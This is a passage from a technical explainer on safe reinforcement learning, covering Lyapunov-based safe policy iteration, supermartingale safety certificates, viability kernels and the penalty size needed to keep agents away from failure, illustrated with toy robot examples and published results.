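In the residual-hazard version of the three-action example, with its usual discount, always guarding has a death cost of 0.0098. With a budget of 0.1, the allowance is about 0.0009 per step, which raises L to 0.1 while the agent is alive. The inequality then permits an average hazard of up to 0.0011, so the agent works with probability 0.103 and otherwise guards. The linear programme gave the same policy for this budget.

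The effect of the allowance depends heavily on which states receive it. Chow and colleagues also give a linear programme that maximises the total allowance, and its solution puts all of it in the state the baseline visits least. When the cost is charged on arrival in the dead state, the least-visited state is the dead state itself. The value of L there is then 10.2 instead of 1, so the agent cannot do anything more dangerous than guarding, and nine-tenths of its budget is unusable.

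The method certifies only the constraint that the designer wrote, so even a budget of 0.5, which lets the agent work until it dies, has a valid certificate. Let L be 0.5 in the living state and 1 on arrival in the dead state. If the agent works, the discounted expected value of L at the next step is 0.99 × (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5) = 0.49995. This is below 0.5, so the inequality holds at every step.

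### Repeated improvement

Chow and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called safe policy iteration, which repeats three steps:

1. It calculates the expected task cost and safety cost of the current policy, and builds L with that policy as the baseline.
2. In each state, it chooses the action probabilities with the lowest expected task cost among those that satisfy the inequality.
3. It makes the resulting policy the new baseline.

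If the first policy meets the budget, every later one does too, and the task cost never rises. A variant, safe value iteration, updates its estimate of each action's value once per round instead of fully evaluating each policy. It also stays within the budget, but Chow and colleagues do not prove that it improves every round. Neither algorithm is guaranteed to find the best policy.

They tested both on a grid of 625 cells. The agent received 1,000 for reaching its destination and lost 1 per move, and 5 percent of moves went to a random neighbouring cell. Each step on an obstacle counted 1 against a safety budget of 5, and each run lasted at most 200 steps. Obstacles covered between none and half of the grid, and each result was an average over 20 trials.

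Safe policy iteration met the budget and performed well at every obstacle density. Safe value iteration also met the budget but performed worse as obstacles became more common. A method with a multiplier came close to the best return at most densities but began to exceed the budget on crowded grids. Four methods that were more cautious met the budget but barely improved on the baseline. On a larger grid of 3,600 cells, safe policy iteration took about 60 rounds of 25 seconds, or 25 minutes, whereas the exact linear programme took more than two and a half hours.

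The obstacles in these tests were not fatal, so a budget of 5 was a real limit, as it would not be for deaths.

### How a poor baseline limits the result

Chow and colleagues prove that the permitted policies include the best one if the baseline is close enough to it. This condition is very demanding. With a budget of 5 and 200 steps, even a baseline that never touched an obstacle would meet it only if its probability of taking any action were within about 0.00006 of the best policy's. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the algorithms did well without checking that it held, though a poor baseline can still keep them from reaching the best policy.

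Suppose a robot can stay in its workshop for a reward of 1 or cross a bridge. If it runs across, it has a 50% chance of falling and being destroyed, and otherwise earns 10. Walking across is safe and earns 4. The safety budget allows at most a 0.1 probability of falling. The baseline policy stays in the workshop, but would run if it were on the bridge.

L is therefore 0.5 on the bridge. If the whole budget is assigned to the workshop, L is 0.1 there, so the robot may go onto the bridge only one time in five. Once on the bridge, it still runs, because L permits this and running has the higher expected reward. The updated policy earns 1.8 on average and uses up the budget, so later rounds change nothing. The best policy within the same budget always crosses, runs one time in five, and earns 4.2. The baseline never goes onto the bridge, but if it would have walked there instead of running, the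 first update would already earn 4.

### When the function may rise by chance

The battery's L falls on every run. A system with random disturbances can rarely guarantee this, so we require only that the expected next value, given everything so far, be no higher than the current one. A quantity M with this property is a *supermartingale*. It can rise on a particular run, but not on average.

If M is never negative, this limits the probability that it ever reaches a level λ. Suppose we freeze M the first time it reaches λ. Freezing cannot raise its expected value, so the expected frozen value at any later step T is at most the starting value M(0). In runs that have reached λ by then, the frozen value is at least λ, and in all others it is at least zero. Therefore

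λ × P(M reaches λ by step T) ≤ M(0)

The right-hand side does not depend on T, so the bound extends to an unlimited future:

P(M ever reaches λ) ≤ M(0) / λ

This is Ville's inequality, which *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) applies to control systems. If M is at least 1 in every failure state, the probability of staying safe forever is at least 1 − M(0). This form of the bound appears in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025).

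Suppose a robot is n metres from a cliff. At each step it moves one metre away with probability 0.6 and one metre closer with probability 0.4. Let M = (2/3)ⁿ, which is 1 at the edge. Its expected next value is 0.6 × (2/3)ⁿ⁺¹ + 0.4 × (2/3)ⁿ⁻¹, which equals (2/3)ⁿ, so M does not rise on average. If the robot starts 10 metres away, M(0) = 0.017, so it has at most a 1.7 percent chance of ever falling.

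Chow and colleagues' Lyapunov function L gives a similar bound without discounting, because the cost so far plus L is also a supermartingale. On their grid, a budget of 5 means the agent has at most a 25 percent chance of spending 20 or more steps on obstacles.

For more complicated systems, a computer has to search for M. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) uses convex optimisation, and *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) uses neural networks. The bound holds only where M satisfies its condition. *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2026) treats any exit from the verified region as a failure. If the chance of leaving is at most ε, the guaranteed probability of success drops from 1 − 1/λ to 1 − 1/λ − ε. With λ = 50 and ε = 0.01, it drops from 98 to 97 percent.

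The robot near the cliff can survive forever because its danger shrinks as it moves away. In the residual-hazard version of the three-action example, the danger never shrinks, so death is certain under every policy. Any valid certificate M that equals 1 at death must then be at least 1 at the start, so it shows only that the probability of death is at most 1, which is useless.

A certificate for a limited period can still be informative. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) uses functions of time and state to bound the probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state. For an agent that guards for 1,000 steps, M can be the probability of dying in the remaining steps, which starts at 0.095 and falls to zero by the end if the agent survives.

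### Provably safe arrival

Finding a Lyapunov function that works for every state of a complex machine is difficult. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) certify only a small *base set* around an equilibrium, such as a vehicle driving straight in the middle of its lane. Inside this set, a simple controller keeps the system close to the equilibrium, and a quadratic Lyapunov function, much like the battery's x², proves that the system never leaves the set.

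Outside the base set, the agent relies on a learned backup policy. A state is recoverable if this policy, simulated from that state, reaches the base set within a fixed time without failing. Training gives the backup policy a value of βᴺ for arriving safely after N steps, where β is below 1, and zero if it fails or never arrives. The policy therefore learns to return quickly, which makes more states recoverable.

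A second stage trains the task policy. Whenever this policy proposes an action that could make recovery impossible, a final layer replaces it with the nearest permitted action. The layer corrects even an untrained policy, so safety does not depend on how well the policy has learned the task.

In the harder of two simulated tests, a quadrotor had to stay below a 3-metre ceiling while following a vertical loop that rose to 3.5 metres. Yun and colleagues trained each method ten times and ran 1,000 test episodes per trained policy. In the table, SAC is an ordinary learning algorithm, and model predictive shielding is another method that has a backup recovery policy.

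| Method | Safe episodes | Position error (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimisation | 70.0% | 10.62 |
| SAC with a multiplier | 58.6% | 1.94 |
| Model predictive shielding | 100% | 1.99 |
| Yun and colleagues, hand-designed backup | 100% | 1.34 |
| Yun and colleagues, learned backup | 100% | 0.59 |

The learned backup policy could recover from 84 percent of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60 percent for the hand-designed one. No episode was safe when Yun and colleagues removed the final layer after training. When they trained without the layer and added it afterward, every episode was safe, but the tracking errors were 41 to 45 percent larger.

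The proof requires a known model with no randomness, a recoverable starting state, and control updates that are frequent enough. It also requires a base set, where the agent can stay indefinitely. The quadrotor's ten state variables describe its position, velocity and orientation, but not its battery, so in the model it can remain in the base set forever, whereas a real quadrotor would run out of power. In the residual-hazard version of the three-action example, no base set exists, because the agent can die whatever it does.

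### The policy that must already survive

Chow and colleagues assume that a feasible baseline policy is available, and suggest using the one with the lowest possible safety cost. The method cannot start if even that policy exceeds the budget. Otherwise, someone still has to find the policy and show that it meets the budget, which is most of the problem when the constraint is the agent's own survival. Even if the runs are independent, it takes 299 without a death to be 95 percent confident that a policy's risk of death per run is below 1 percent.

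Chow and colleagues started their learning experiments from a random policy to make the task harder. Once the algorithm had found a safe policy, the later ones remained safe. But an agent with only one life might die before finding that first safe policy.

Errors in the estimates create a further risk. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, extended the method to continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, and tested it on a real robot indoors. Because they use neural networks instead of exact calculations, they claim only that each policy nearly satisfies the constraint. If a policy violates it, a safeguard makes the next update reduce the safety cost, which is too late if the violation was fatal.

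Some machines have an obvious baseline. A wheeled robot can usually stop where it is, and its designers may have years of evidence that parked robots survive. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent, so before its designers can use the method to improve how it flies, they need a policy that can land it.

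## Viability kernels: staying where survival remains possible

A viability method starts from the failure states and works backwards to find every state in which survival is still possible, whereas a Lyapunov method needs a policy or region already known to be safe. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed the underlying theory. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) follows him in defining the *viability kernel* as the largest set of non-failed states from which the agent always has an action that keeps it inside the set.

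The definition requires the largest set because smaller sets can meet its other conditions. For example, if a robot can sit on its charger forever, a set containing only the charger meets them. The kernel also includes every state from which the robot can get back to the charger in time. A state outside the kernel is either already a failure or will lead to one within a finite time, whatever the agent does.

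### Finding the kernel by deletion

For a process with finitely many states and known transitions, a short algorithm finds the kernel:

1. Start with all states that have not failed.
2. Delete every state that has no action certain to lead to a remaining state.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round deletes nothing.

Suppose a robot works in a corridor with a charger at one end and three cells beyond it. At each step it can move one cell or wait. Every step uses one unit of battery, except waiting on the charger, which uses none. Reaching the charger refills the battery to four units, even if the robot used its last unit to get there. If the battery runs out anywhere else, the robot is permanently lost. The table shows what the algorithm does with the 12 states in which the robot is away from the charger and still has battery left.

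| Battery | One cell away | Two cells away | Three cells away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 3 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 2 | Kept | Kept | Deleted in round 2 |
| 1 | Kept | Deleted in round 1 | Deleted in round 1 |

Round 1 deletes the two states in which every action empties the battery away from the charger. The state three cells away with two units left remains, because the robot can take one more step without running out. Round 2 deletes that state too, because the step can only lead to a state already deleted. A robot there still has charge but cannot avoid running out. Round 3 deletes nothing, so the kernel consists of the charger and the nine states left in the table.

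A robot that leaves the charger with a full battery may therefore go as far as the second cell. It arrives with two units and must turn back at once.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the deletion step as

K(k + 1) = K(k) ∩ Pre(K(k))

where K(0) contains all non-failed states and Pre(K) contains every state with an action that leads into K with probability one. Each intermediate set K(k) has a meaning of its own, as the states from which the agent can be certain of avoiding failure for the next k steps. Wang and Zhang prove that these sets shrink to the kernel even when there are infinitely many states, under some continuity conditions. Stopping early leaves doomed states in the set. After one round, for example, the corridor set still includes the robot with two units in the third cell.

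### When outcomes depend on chance

Now suppose that each step away from the charger, including the step that leaves it, uses two units instead of one with probability 0.1. The deletion rule keeps a state only if survival from it is certain, so we must assume the extra drain at every step. Only five states remain: the charger, the first cell with at least two units, and the second cell with four. The robot may no longer visit the second cell from the charger.

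A designer who finds this too strict can accept every state from which the probability of survival is at least 1 − δ. The robot's best chance is to go straight back to the charger and stay there, which gives these probabilities of surviving forever:

| Battery | One cell away | Two cells away | Three cells away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.972 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 |
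| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

With δ = 0.05, the set grows from five states to seven, but it is less useful than the kernel because bad luck can now take the robot outside it. From the second cell with three units, a step that uses two units leaves the robot in the first cell with one unit, which is outside the set. The robot then needs another rule, or a running total of its remaining risk like the one in Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield.

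*Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2022) replaces probabilities with an opponent who chooses the worst possible disturbance at each step, after the agent has chosen its action. The kernel contains the states from which the agent can stay within its limits whatever the opponent does. In the corridor, these are the same five states we get by requiring certainty.

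In the residual-hazard version of the three-action example, every action can kill the agent, so the first round deletes the only living state and the kernel is empty. Under the finite-horizon requirement of Eisele and colleagues, with 1,000 steps and δ = 0.05, the living state is viable again because an agent that always hides survives with probability 0.951. At δ = 0.04, the kernel is empty again. Even at δ = 0.05, the agent cannot work for even one step and can guard in at most 25 of the 1,000 steps, so the survival requirement determines almost all of its behavior.

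### Learning the kernel through reachability values

The deletion algorithm has to go through every state. Engineers can divide continuous states, such as a robot's position and speed, into a grid, but the grid soon becomes too large as variables are added. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical limit at about five continuous variables. With 100 grid points per variable, five variables give 10 billion cells, and the ten that describe Yun and colleagues' quadrotor would give 10²⁰.

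*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* assigns each state a number whose sign shows whether the state is in the kernel, and reinforcement learning can estimate that number from experience. Let h(s) be positive in failed states and zero or negative elsewhere. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, who assume that outcomes do not depend on chance, define the safety value of a state as the worst h the agent will ever encounter if it acts as safely as possible. This value satisfies

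V(s) = max{ h(s), min over actions a of V(s′) }

and the state is in the kernel exactly when V(s) ≤ 0.

For a car approaching a barrier, h could be the negative of the distance to the barrier. If the car is 10 metres away and needs 15 metres to stop, h is −10 but V is +5, because even with the hardest braking the car would go 5 metres too far.

Learning algorithms usually need a discount factor to guarantee that their estimates converge, and discounting can change which states count as safe. An update that Hsu and colleagues describe from earlier work becomes, with the signs used here,

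V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), min over actions a of V(s′) }

Suppose h is −1 while the agent lives and 1 once it is dead, and the agent is certain to die in n steps. Then V = 2γⁿ − 1. With γ = 0.99, this is negative whenever death is at least 69 steps away, so the update classifies the doomed agent as safe. A machine that is slowly wearing out would be classified as safe until shortly before it failed.

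Li and colleagues avoid this with a different value function, which is exactly zero inside the kernel and negative outside it for any discount factor below 1. But the negative values can be tiny. At γ = 0.99, an unavoidable violation of size 1 at step 1,000 gives a value of about −0.00004, which could easily be lost in a neural network's approximation error. Wang and Zhang raise this problem with discounted values in general and replace them with yes-or-no labels.

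Their method learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions. In each round, it labels a transition "yes" if the transition caused no violation and led to a state in the previous round's set, then trains a network to predict these labels. Wrongly deleting a state is worse than wrongly keeping one, because later rounds can delete states but can't restore them, and losing one state can lead to the deletion of others that depended on it. The method therefore keeps any recorded state that was followed by enough safe steps, and keeps other states if the estimated probability of a "yes" is at least 0.1.

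Wang and Zhang tested the method on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can avoid a circular obstacle only by steering. The data consisted of 200,000 transitions. They compared the result with an accurate numerical solution and with two other methods: FVI, which uses the car's known equations of motion, and FISOR, which learns discounted values from the same data.

| Method | Overlap with the kernel | Doomed states accepted | Viable states rejected | Training time |
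|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 seconds |
| FVI | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 seconds |
| FISOR | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 seconds |

The overlap score counts both accepting a doomed state and rejecting a viable one as errors. If failure is fatal, the first error is far worse. By that standard FISOR did best, although Wang and Zhang criticise it as too conservative.

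They also tested their method on 17 robot and driving tasks, and it stayed within a cost limit of 10 on all of them. The average cost per run was about 0.4 on the robot tasks and 0.3 on the driving tasks. These averages are low if a unit of cost represents speeding or leaving the road, but too high if it represents a destroyed machine. An agent that learns from records doesn't have to die to collect the data. However, the records must include other machines' failures, since a doomed state that never leads to a recorded failure will remain in the set.

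### Estimating the chance of failure

*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) extends Yu and colleagues' approach to random outcomes by learning φ(s), the probability of ever violating the constraint from state s, which Geibel and Wysotzki call risk. Let φ* be this probability under the safest policy. The agent's objective weights its reward by 1 − φ* and its safety cost by φ*. Where φ* is zero, the agent maximises reward and must keep its expected safety cost at zero. Where φ* is 1, it only tries to reduce the cost. Ganai and colleagues point out that Yu and colleagues' method, which minimises the worst violation outside the kernel, may leave the agent committing smaller violations indefinitely. An agent that minimises the total cost has a reason to return to safety.

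They tested this on simulated tasks with up to 76 observed variables. In one task, a robot had to press particular buttons while avoiding moving obstacles. Yu and colleagues' method earned slightly more reward than theirs on this task but committed more than three times as many violations. A standard multiplier method with a cost budget of zero committed few violations but earned almost no reward.

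The ability to return is of little use when the violation is death, because a dead agent can't return. In a deterministic process, a doomed agent can't either, since a route back to safety would mean that it was never doomed. In the residual version, death is eventually certain, so φ* is 1, reward has no weight, and the agent hides at every step. Ganai and colleagues leave safety during training and within a single lifetime as open problems.

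Eisele and colleagues address safety during training by letting most failures happen in a learned model. A safety filter, trained inside this model, corrects any action that would take the agent out of the kernel. Several networks predict the next state, and the model is probably unreliable where their predictions disagree, so the filter treats entering such a region as a failure. As the agent collects more data within the reliable region, that region grows and the filter permits more actions.

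The tests used a cart that had to balance a pole while moving to a goal at the edge of its track, and a two-legged walker with 17 state variables. The new method cut failures during training at least 100-fold compared with every alternative. On the cart task, it failed at most once per training run. It earned at least as much reward as the other safe methods, but less than a method with no safety mechanism.

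The filter assumes that disagreement between the networks reveals unknown dangers. If the networks have all learned only from steps the agent survived, they may agree that working is harmless. The initial data would therefore have to include deaths if the hazard is fatal.

### Counting the actions that remain

Membership in a viability kernel is yes or no, so it doesn't show how close the agent is to the edge. Heim and colleagues therefore define a safety measure Λ(s), the quantity of actions in state s that keep the agent in the kernel. This is the number of such actions when the list of actions is finite, and the size of the viable range when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a robot's leg. Λ(s) is positive inside the kernel and zero outside.

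In the original corridor, without the extra drain, a robot one cell from the charger with three units has three viable actions: going back, waiting or going on. In the second cell with two units, its only viable action is to turn back. In the third cell with one unit, it has none. The measure falls as the robot's margin for error shrinks, before its position becomes hopeless. A designer who expects disturbances can also require Λ to stay above some positive level, which here could rule out the trip to the second cell.

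To learn the measure, the agent tries an action and records 0 if it fails. Otherwise it records its current estimate of Λ for the state it reaches. Heim and colleagues prove that, with unlimited random sampling in a finite process, the estimate for every action that leads out of the kernel converges to zero. In practice they use a statistical model that predicts Λ for similar, untried actions, with an uncertainty for each prediction. The agent chooses the action with the most uncertain prediction among those it considers safe enough.

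Heim and colleagues tested this on a simulated spaceship hovering against gravity and on a simplified model of a running robot. The failure rate was 8 percent in both cases, with about 20 crashes in 250 samples for the spaceship and about 40 falls in 500 samples for the runner. The agent could locate the edge of the kernel with few or no failures where the measure declined smoothly towards it, but needed many more where the measure dropped abruptly. They recommend the method for systems in which failures are "costly but not critical", which excludes cases where failure would end the agent.

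The constraint requires that the number of viable actions never reach zero. Like an almost-sure constraint, it leaves no allowance for violations, and no amount of reward can compensate for losing the last viable action. The number of viable actions resembles empowerment, which is also lowest in death, but the agent only has to keep it above zero. An agent that tried to maximise it might neglect its task.

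However, the number of viable actions is a poor measure of how safe a state is. The charger has only two, waiting and leaving, so it scores lower on Λ than the first cell with three units, even though it is the only place where the robot can survive forever without moving. Adding a second way to wait would raise the charger's score without making the robot safer.

The measure also gives no guidance when survival cannot be certain. In the residual version, it is zero in every state, so hiding looks no better than working. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, use a quantity that can still rank the options, the long-run survival rate

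λₛ = lim (1/n) log P(no failure in the first n steps)

as n grows. In an example with one living state, this is just the logarithm of the survival probability per step. It is about −0.01 for working, −0.0001 for guarding and −0.00005 for hiding. Maximising it makes the agent hide, so the problem is no longer infeasible, but survival becomes dominant. Lin and colleagues assign the task and the agent's safety to separate controls. They assume that some safety control can meet the requirement, which is false in the residual version if the requirement is never to fail.

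### Freedom inside the kernel

The main argument for viability constraints is that they restrict the agent only when its survival is at stake. According to Yu and colleagues, the agent has to take the safest action only at the boundary of the kernel and can pursue reward elsewhere. They criticise methods based on barrier and other energy functions for certifying fewer states as safe than they could, which keeps the agent out of states where it could safely earn more reward.

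In the avoidable-hazard version, guarding and hiding both keep the agent in the kernel, so the agent guards because that earns more reward, as it does under an almost-sure constraint. A large enough penalty for failure can also keep an optimal policy inside the kernel, without anyone computing the kernel in advance.

The kernel does not ensure that the agent does anything useful. Hsu and colleagues observe that a robot can usually stay safe by staying still, so they also require it to reach a target. Their *reach-avoid set* contains the states from which the agent can reach the target without failing first, but it does not guarantee that the agent survives afterward. Suppose the corridor robot has to deliver a parcel to the third cell. The charger is in the reach-avoid set because the robot can get from there to the third cell, but it arrives with one unit of battery left, which is too little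 to return. If the agent must survive after reaching the target, the target has to lie inside the kernel.

The boundary also depends on which endings count as failure. If the designer lets an operator switch the robot off safely, a stranded robot that can still be switched off in time is no longer doomed, so the kernel grows.

If the model leaves out a hazard, the kernel can include states from which survival isn't guaranteed. Suppose the corridor robot sometimes uses two units per step, but its model always predicts one. The algorithm then accepts ten states when only five can guarantee survival, and it permits trips to the second cell. Even if the robot checks its battery after every step and turns back whenever the model's predictions require it, it dies on about 24 percent of the trips it attempts.

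## A finite penalty for failure in place of a constraint

The formulations so far all add something to the ordinary learning problem, such as a budget, a certificate or a map of the states from which survival is possible. A simpler approach is to subtract a finite penalty from the agent's reward when it fails and train it with a standard learning algorithm. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, argue that a designer with a good enough reward function does not need a separate cost function or a new learning objective.

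Engineers have long used finite penalties for failure and chosen their size by trial and error. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that under certain conditions some finite penalty produces exactly the same behaviour as a strict constraint, and that every larger penalty does too.

### Why a larger penalty can be harmless

The agent's problem is to maximise

Σ γᵗ r(t) − p γᵀ

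where p is the penalty and T is the step at which the agent fails. If it never fails, the second term is zero. Massiani and colleagues say that this problem has a *safe value function* if every optimal policy avoids failure from all states in the viability kernel and earns as much there as any safe policy can.

The proof compares states inside and outside the kernel. An agent outside the kernel fails within a limited time whatever it does, so raising p lowers the value of every state there without limit. An agent inside the kernel can avoid failure forever and never incur the penalty, so the value of its best safe policy doesn't depend on p. At some finite p, leaving the kernel becomes worse than any way of staying in it. Raising p further doesn't change the agent's choices, because it only lowers the value of states the agent never visits.

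The theorem assumes that each action has a single, certain outcome, that the agent starts inside the kernel, that rewards are bounded, and that there is a limit to how long a doomed agent can last. It describes the optimal policy, which a learning algorithm may not find. If a neural network estimates the values, changing the estimates for doomed states can also change those for viable ones, and Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is still enough in that case.

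A penalty can replace only a constraint that permits no failure. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which an agent can stay where it is for no reward or take a fatal action for a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.1, and a budget on discounted risk allows the agent to take the fatal action with probability 0.1. If the penalty is below 10, the agent always takes the fatal action, and if it is above 10, it never does. At exactly 10, every probability of taking the fatal action is equally good, so an algorithm could return the policy the designer wanted or one that always fails.

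### How large the penalty has to be

Thomas and colleagues derive a simple formula for a penalty C that the agent pays at every step after failure:

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards, and H is the longest time a doomed agent can last. An agent that leaves the safe states earns at most r_max per step for up to H steps, then loses C at every step. One that stays earns at least r_min at every step forever. The formula makes the worst safe outcome better than the best unsafe one.

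With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 0.11 if H is 10, 1.73 if H is 100, and about 23,000 if H is 1,000. The equivalent one-time penalties for entering the failure state are about 11, 173 and 2.3 million. A modest penalty can therefore prevent a collision, but preventing slow, irreversible wear requires a very large one, because the agent discounts a distant penalty almost to nothing.

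Massiani and colleagues calculate the exact threshold that a penalty must exceed to keep a robot from driving off a shelf. The robot receives −1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, which takes 5 units from the edge. If it drives over the edge, it receives +1 per unit of time while it falls and then breaks. A reward at time t is multiplied by e^(−t/τ), so a larger τ makes the robot more far-sighted. For a fall lasting 1 unit, the threshold is 59 at τ = 0.2, 4.4 at τ = 1 and 5.4 at τ = 10. The threshold rises again because a far-sighted robot gives more weight to the negative rewards along the whole shelf, which make driving off more attractive. If the fall takes 5 units, the threshold at τ = 1 rises to 295. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the earliest state from which failure is inevitable, which here means leaving the shelf rather than hitting the floor.

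Their other example is a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with a discount factor of 0.6. They tried three reward functions for keeping it at a certain height:

| Reward | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 for resting at the target height, otherwise 0 | Any above 0 |
| 1 for being near the target height at any speed | 111 |
| −1 for moving fast, with a further charge for using the thruster | 136 |

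With the first reward, the satellite can succeed only by staying safe. The second also rewards a satellite that is passing through the target height too fast to save itself. The third penalises it for manoeuvres that may be necessary for survival. Designers often use rewards like the last two to give a learning agent more frequent feedback.

In practice, a penalty far above the threshold can slow learning. Thomas and colleagues tested their method on four simulated walking and running robots. The method recalculated C from the rewards seen so far and used a learned model to look 10 steps ahead. It earned at least as much reward as other safe methods, with a fraction of the violations. When they fixed C by hand, larger values led to fewer violations but slower improvement at the task.

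### Rewarding the agent for keeping its options open

In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues add a bonus for unpredictable behaviour. At each step the agent receives its usual reward plus the *entropy* of its choice multiplied by a factor α, called the *temperature*. The entropy is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and ln n if it chooses among n actions with equal probability. Standard algorithms such as soft actor-critic use this bonus to encourage exploration, but Massiani and colleagues study its effect on the final policy.

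With the bonus, no finite penalty reproduces the constrained solution exactly, because the optimal policy gives every action some probability, including fatal ones. A large enough penalty brings the probability of each action that leaves the kernel below any chosen δ, and brings the rest of the policy as close as desired to the constrained solution. Always taking the most probable action, called the policy's *mode*, is then safe and matches the mode of the constrained solution.

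An agent with one life would have to take the policy's most probable action at every step from the start. If δ is 0.001 and a fatal action is always available, an agent that samples from the full policy could have a 63 percent chance of taking that action within 1,000 steps. The penalty also has to grow with the temperature, because at a high enough temperature the entropy bonus outweighs any fixed penalty.

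The entropy bonus favours states where a safe agent has many viable actions. In a state where only k actions keep the agent in the kernel, a safe policy has an entropy of at most ln k. On a grid with a cliff, this maximum is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 in an open cell, but ln 3 ≈ 1.10 in a cell beside the edge, where one of the four moves is fatal. The agent therefore keeps away from the edge, and takes a longer route to do so at higher temperatures.

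Heim and colleagues proposed the number k as their safety measure, but adding up its logarithm along a route would be misleading, because a state can have many viable actions that mostly lead to states with very few. Entropy avoids this because it depends on how the policy spreads its choices, so options the policy doesn't use don't add to it.

However, entropy counts actions even if they have no effect. In one version of the cliff task, an agent that falls in stays there forever and keeps collecting the full bonus, because it can still choose among four useless moves. Empowerment would be zero there. If the fatal state is the agent's death, the designer should stop the bonus at that point. Massiani and colleagues did this in their robot tests by ending the episode at failure.

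Those tests used a pendulum and a one-legged hopping robot. The pendulum's reward increased as it got closer to 40 degrees, but its motor was too weak to hold it there, and it failed at 90 degrees. Massiani and colleagues trained 25 policies at each temperature without noise, then ran each policy's mode 100 times with random disturbances to its actions. The table shows how often the two systems avoided failure. The pendulum's own actions range from −2 to 2, and the hopper's from −1 to 1.

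| Robot and largest disturbance | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, none | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum, 1.0 | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum, 1.6 | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Hopper, none | 93% | 100% | 96% |
| Hopper, 0.5 | 31% | 54% | 95% |
| Hopper, 1.0 | 0% | 14% | 34% |

Higher temperatures kept the pendulum closer to upright and made the hopper's gait slower. In some high-temperature runs, the hopper learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright. Some hoppers fell even without disturbances, so a learned policy can fall well short of the theorem.

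### The threshold in the three-action example

Suppose the agent in the three-action example pays a penalty P once, on arrival in the dead state. If V is the value of being alive, dying costs it V + P in total, so it chooses the action with the highest

r − γ h (V + P)

where r is the reward and h is the hazard. In the avoidable-hazard version, guarding forever is worth V = 20. Working earns 0.8 more per step but adds a hazard of 0.01, so the agent prefers to guard if

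0.99 × 0.01 × (20 + P) > 0.8

which gives P > 60.8. No larger penalty changes this, because a guarding agent never pays it. Even with a penalty of a billion, the agent still guards and its value is still 20.

The theorem does not strictly cover this case, because working has a random outcome. But Massiani and colleagues expect it to extend to random systems in which some policy always avoids failure, as guarding does here. The threshold then also depends on how small a risk the designer wants to rule out. If working killed the agent only once in a million steps, the penalty would have to exceed about 808,000 to stop the agent from working.

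### When some hazard remains

In the residual-hazard version, the agent may pay the penalty whatever it does, so a larger penalty can change which action it prefers.

| Penalty for death | Avoidable hazard | Residual hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60.8 | Work | Work |
| 60.8 to 62.4 | Guard | Work |
| 62.4 to about 4,060 | Guard | Guard |
| Above about 4,060 | Guard | Hide |

If the penalty P is above 4,060, the agent gives up all its reward to reduce its hazard from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. Guarding earns 0.2 more per step than hiding but adds a hazard of 0.00005, so the two are equally good when V + P is about 4,040. Expected penalties reduce V to −20 at that point, so P is 4,060. A designer who sets the penalty at a million to be safe therefore gets an agent that always hides and does nothing useful.

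This does not contradict the theorem, whose assumptions rule out such hazards. Massiani and colleagues note that their definition of safety is unsuitable if no policy can be sure of avoiding failure, and they expect penalties to make policies worse at the task. They recommend a limit on risk instead. A designer can rely on their guarantee about large penalties only after establishing that the agent can reduce its risk of failure to exactly zero.

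Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random outcomes that separates actions by their lowest achievable probability of eventual failure. An action is acceptable if this probability is below p. Any other action must lead to failure within H steps with probability at least q. Their penalty formula works only if qγᴴ is greater than p, but they also state that q can't exceed p, so the condition never holds. The extension also wouldn't help in the residual version, where death is eventually certain and so no action is acceptable for any p.

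Nangue Tasse and colleagues deal with random outcomes by defining a safe policy differently, as one that minimises the probability of failure regardless of the task reward. By this standard, hiding is the correct behaviour. They study undiscounted tasks that always end, either safely or in failure, and propose a penalty of

(R_max − R_min) × D / C

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards. D is the longest expected time to an ending under any policy. C measures how much control the agent has over its fate. For each pair of policies, one finds the state where their chances of a safe ending differ most, and C is the smallest of these differences. If the policies barely differ in safety, C is small and the penalty must be large.

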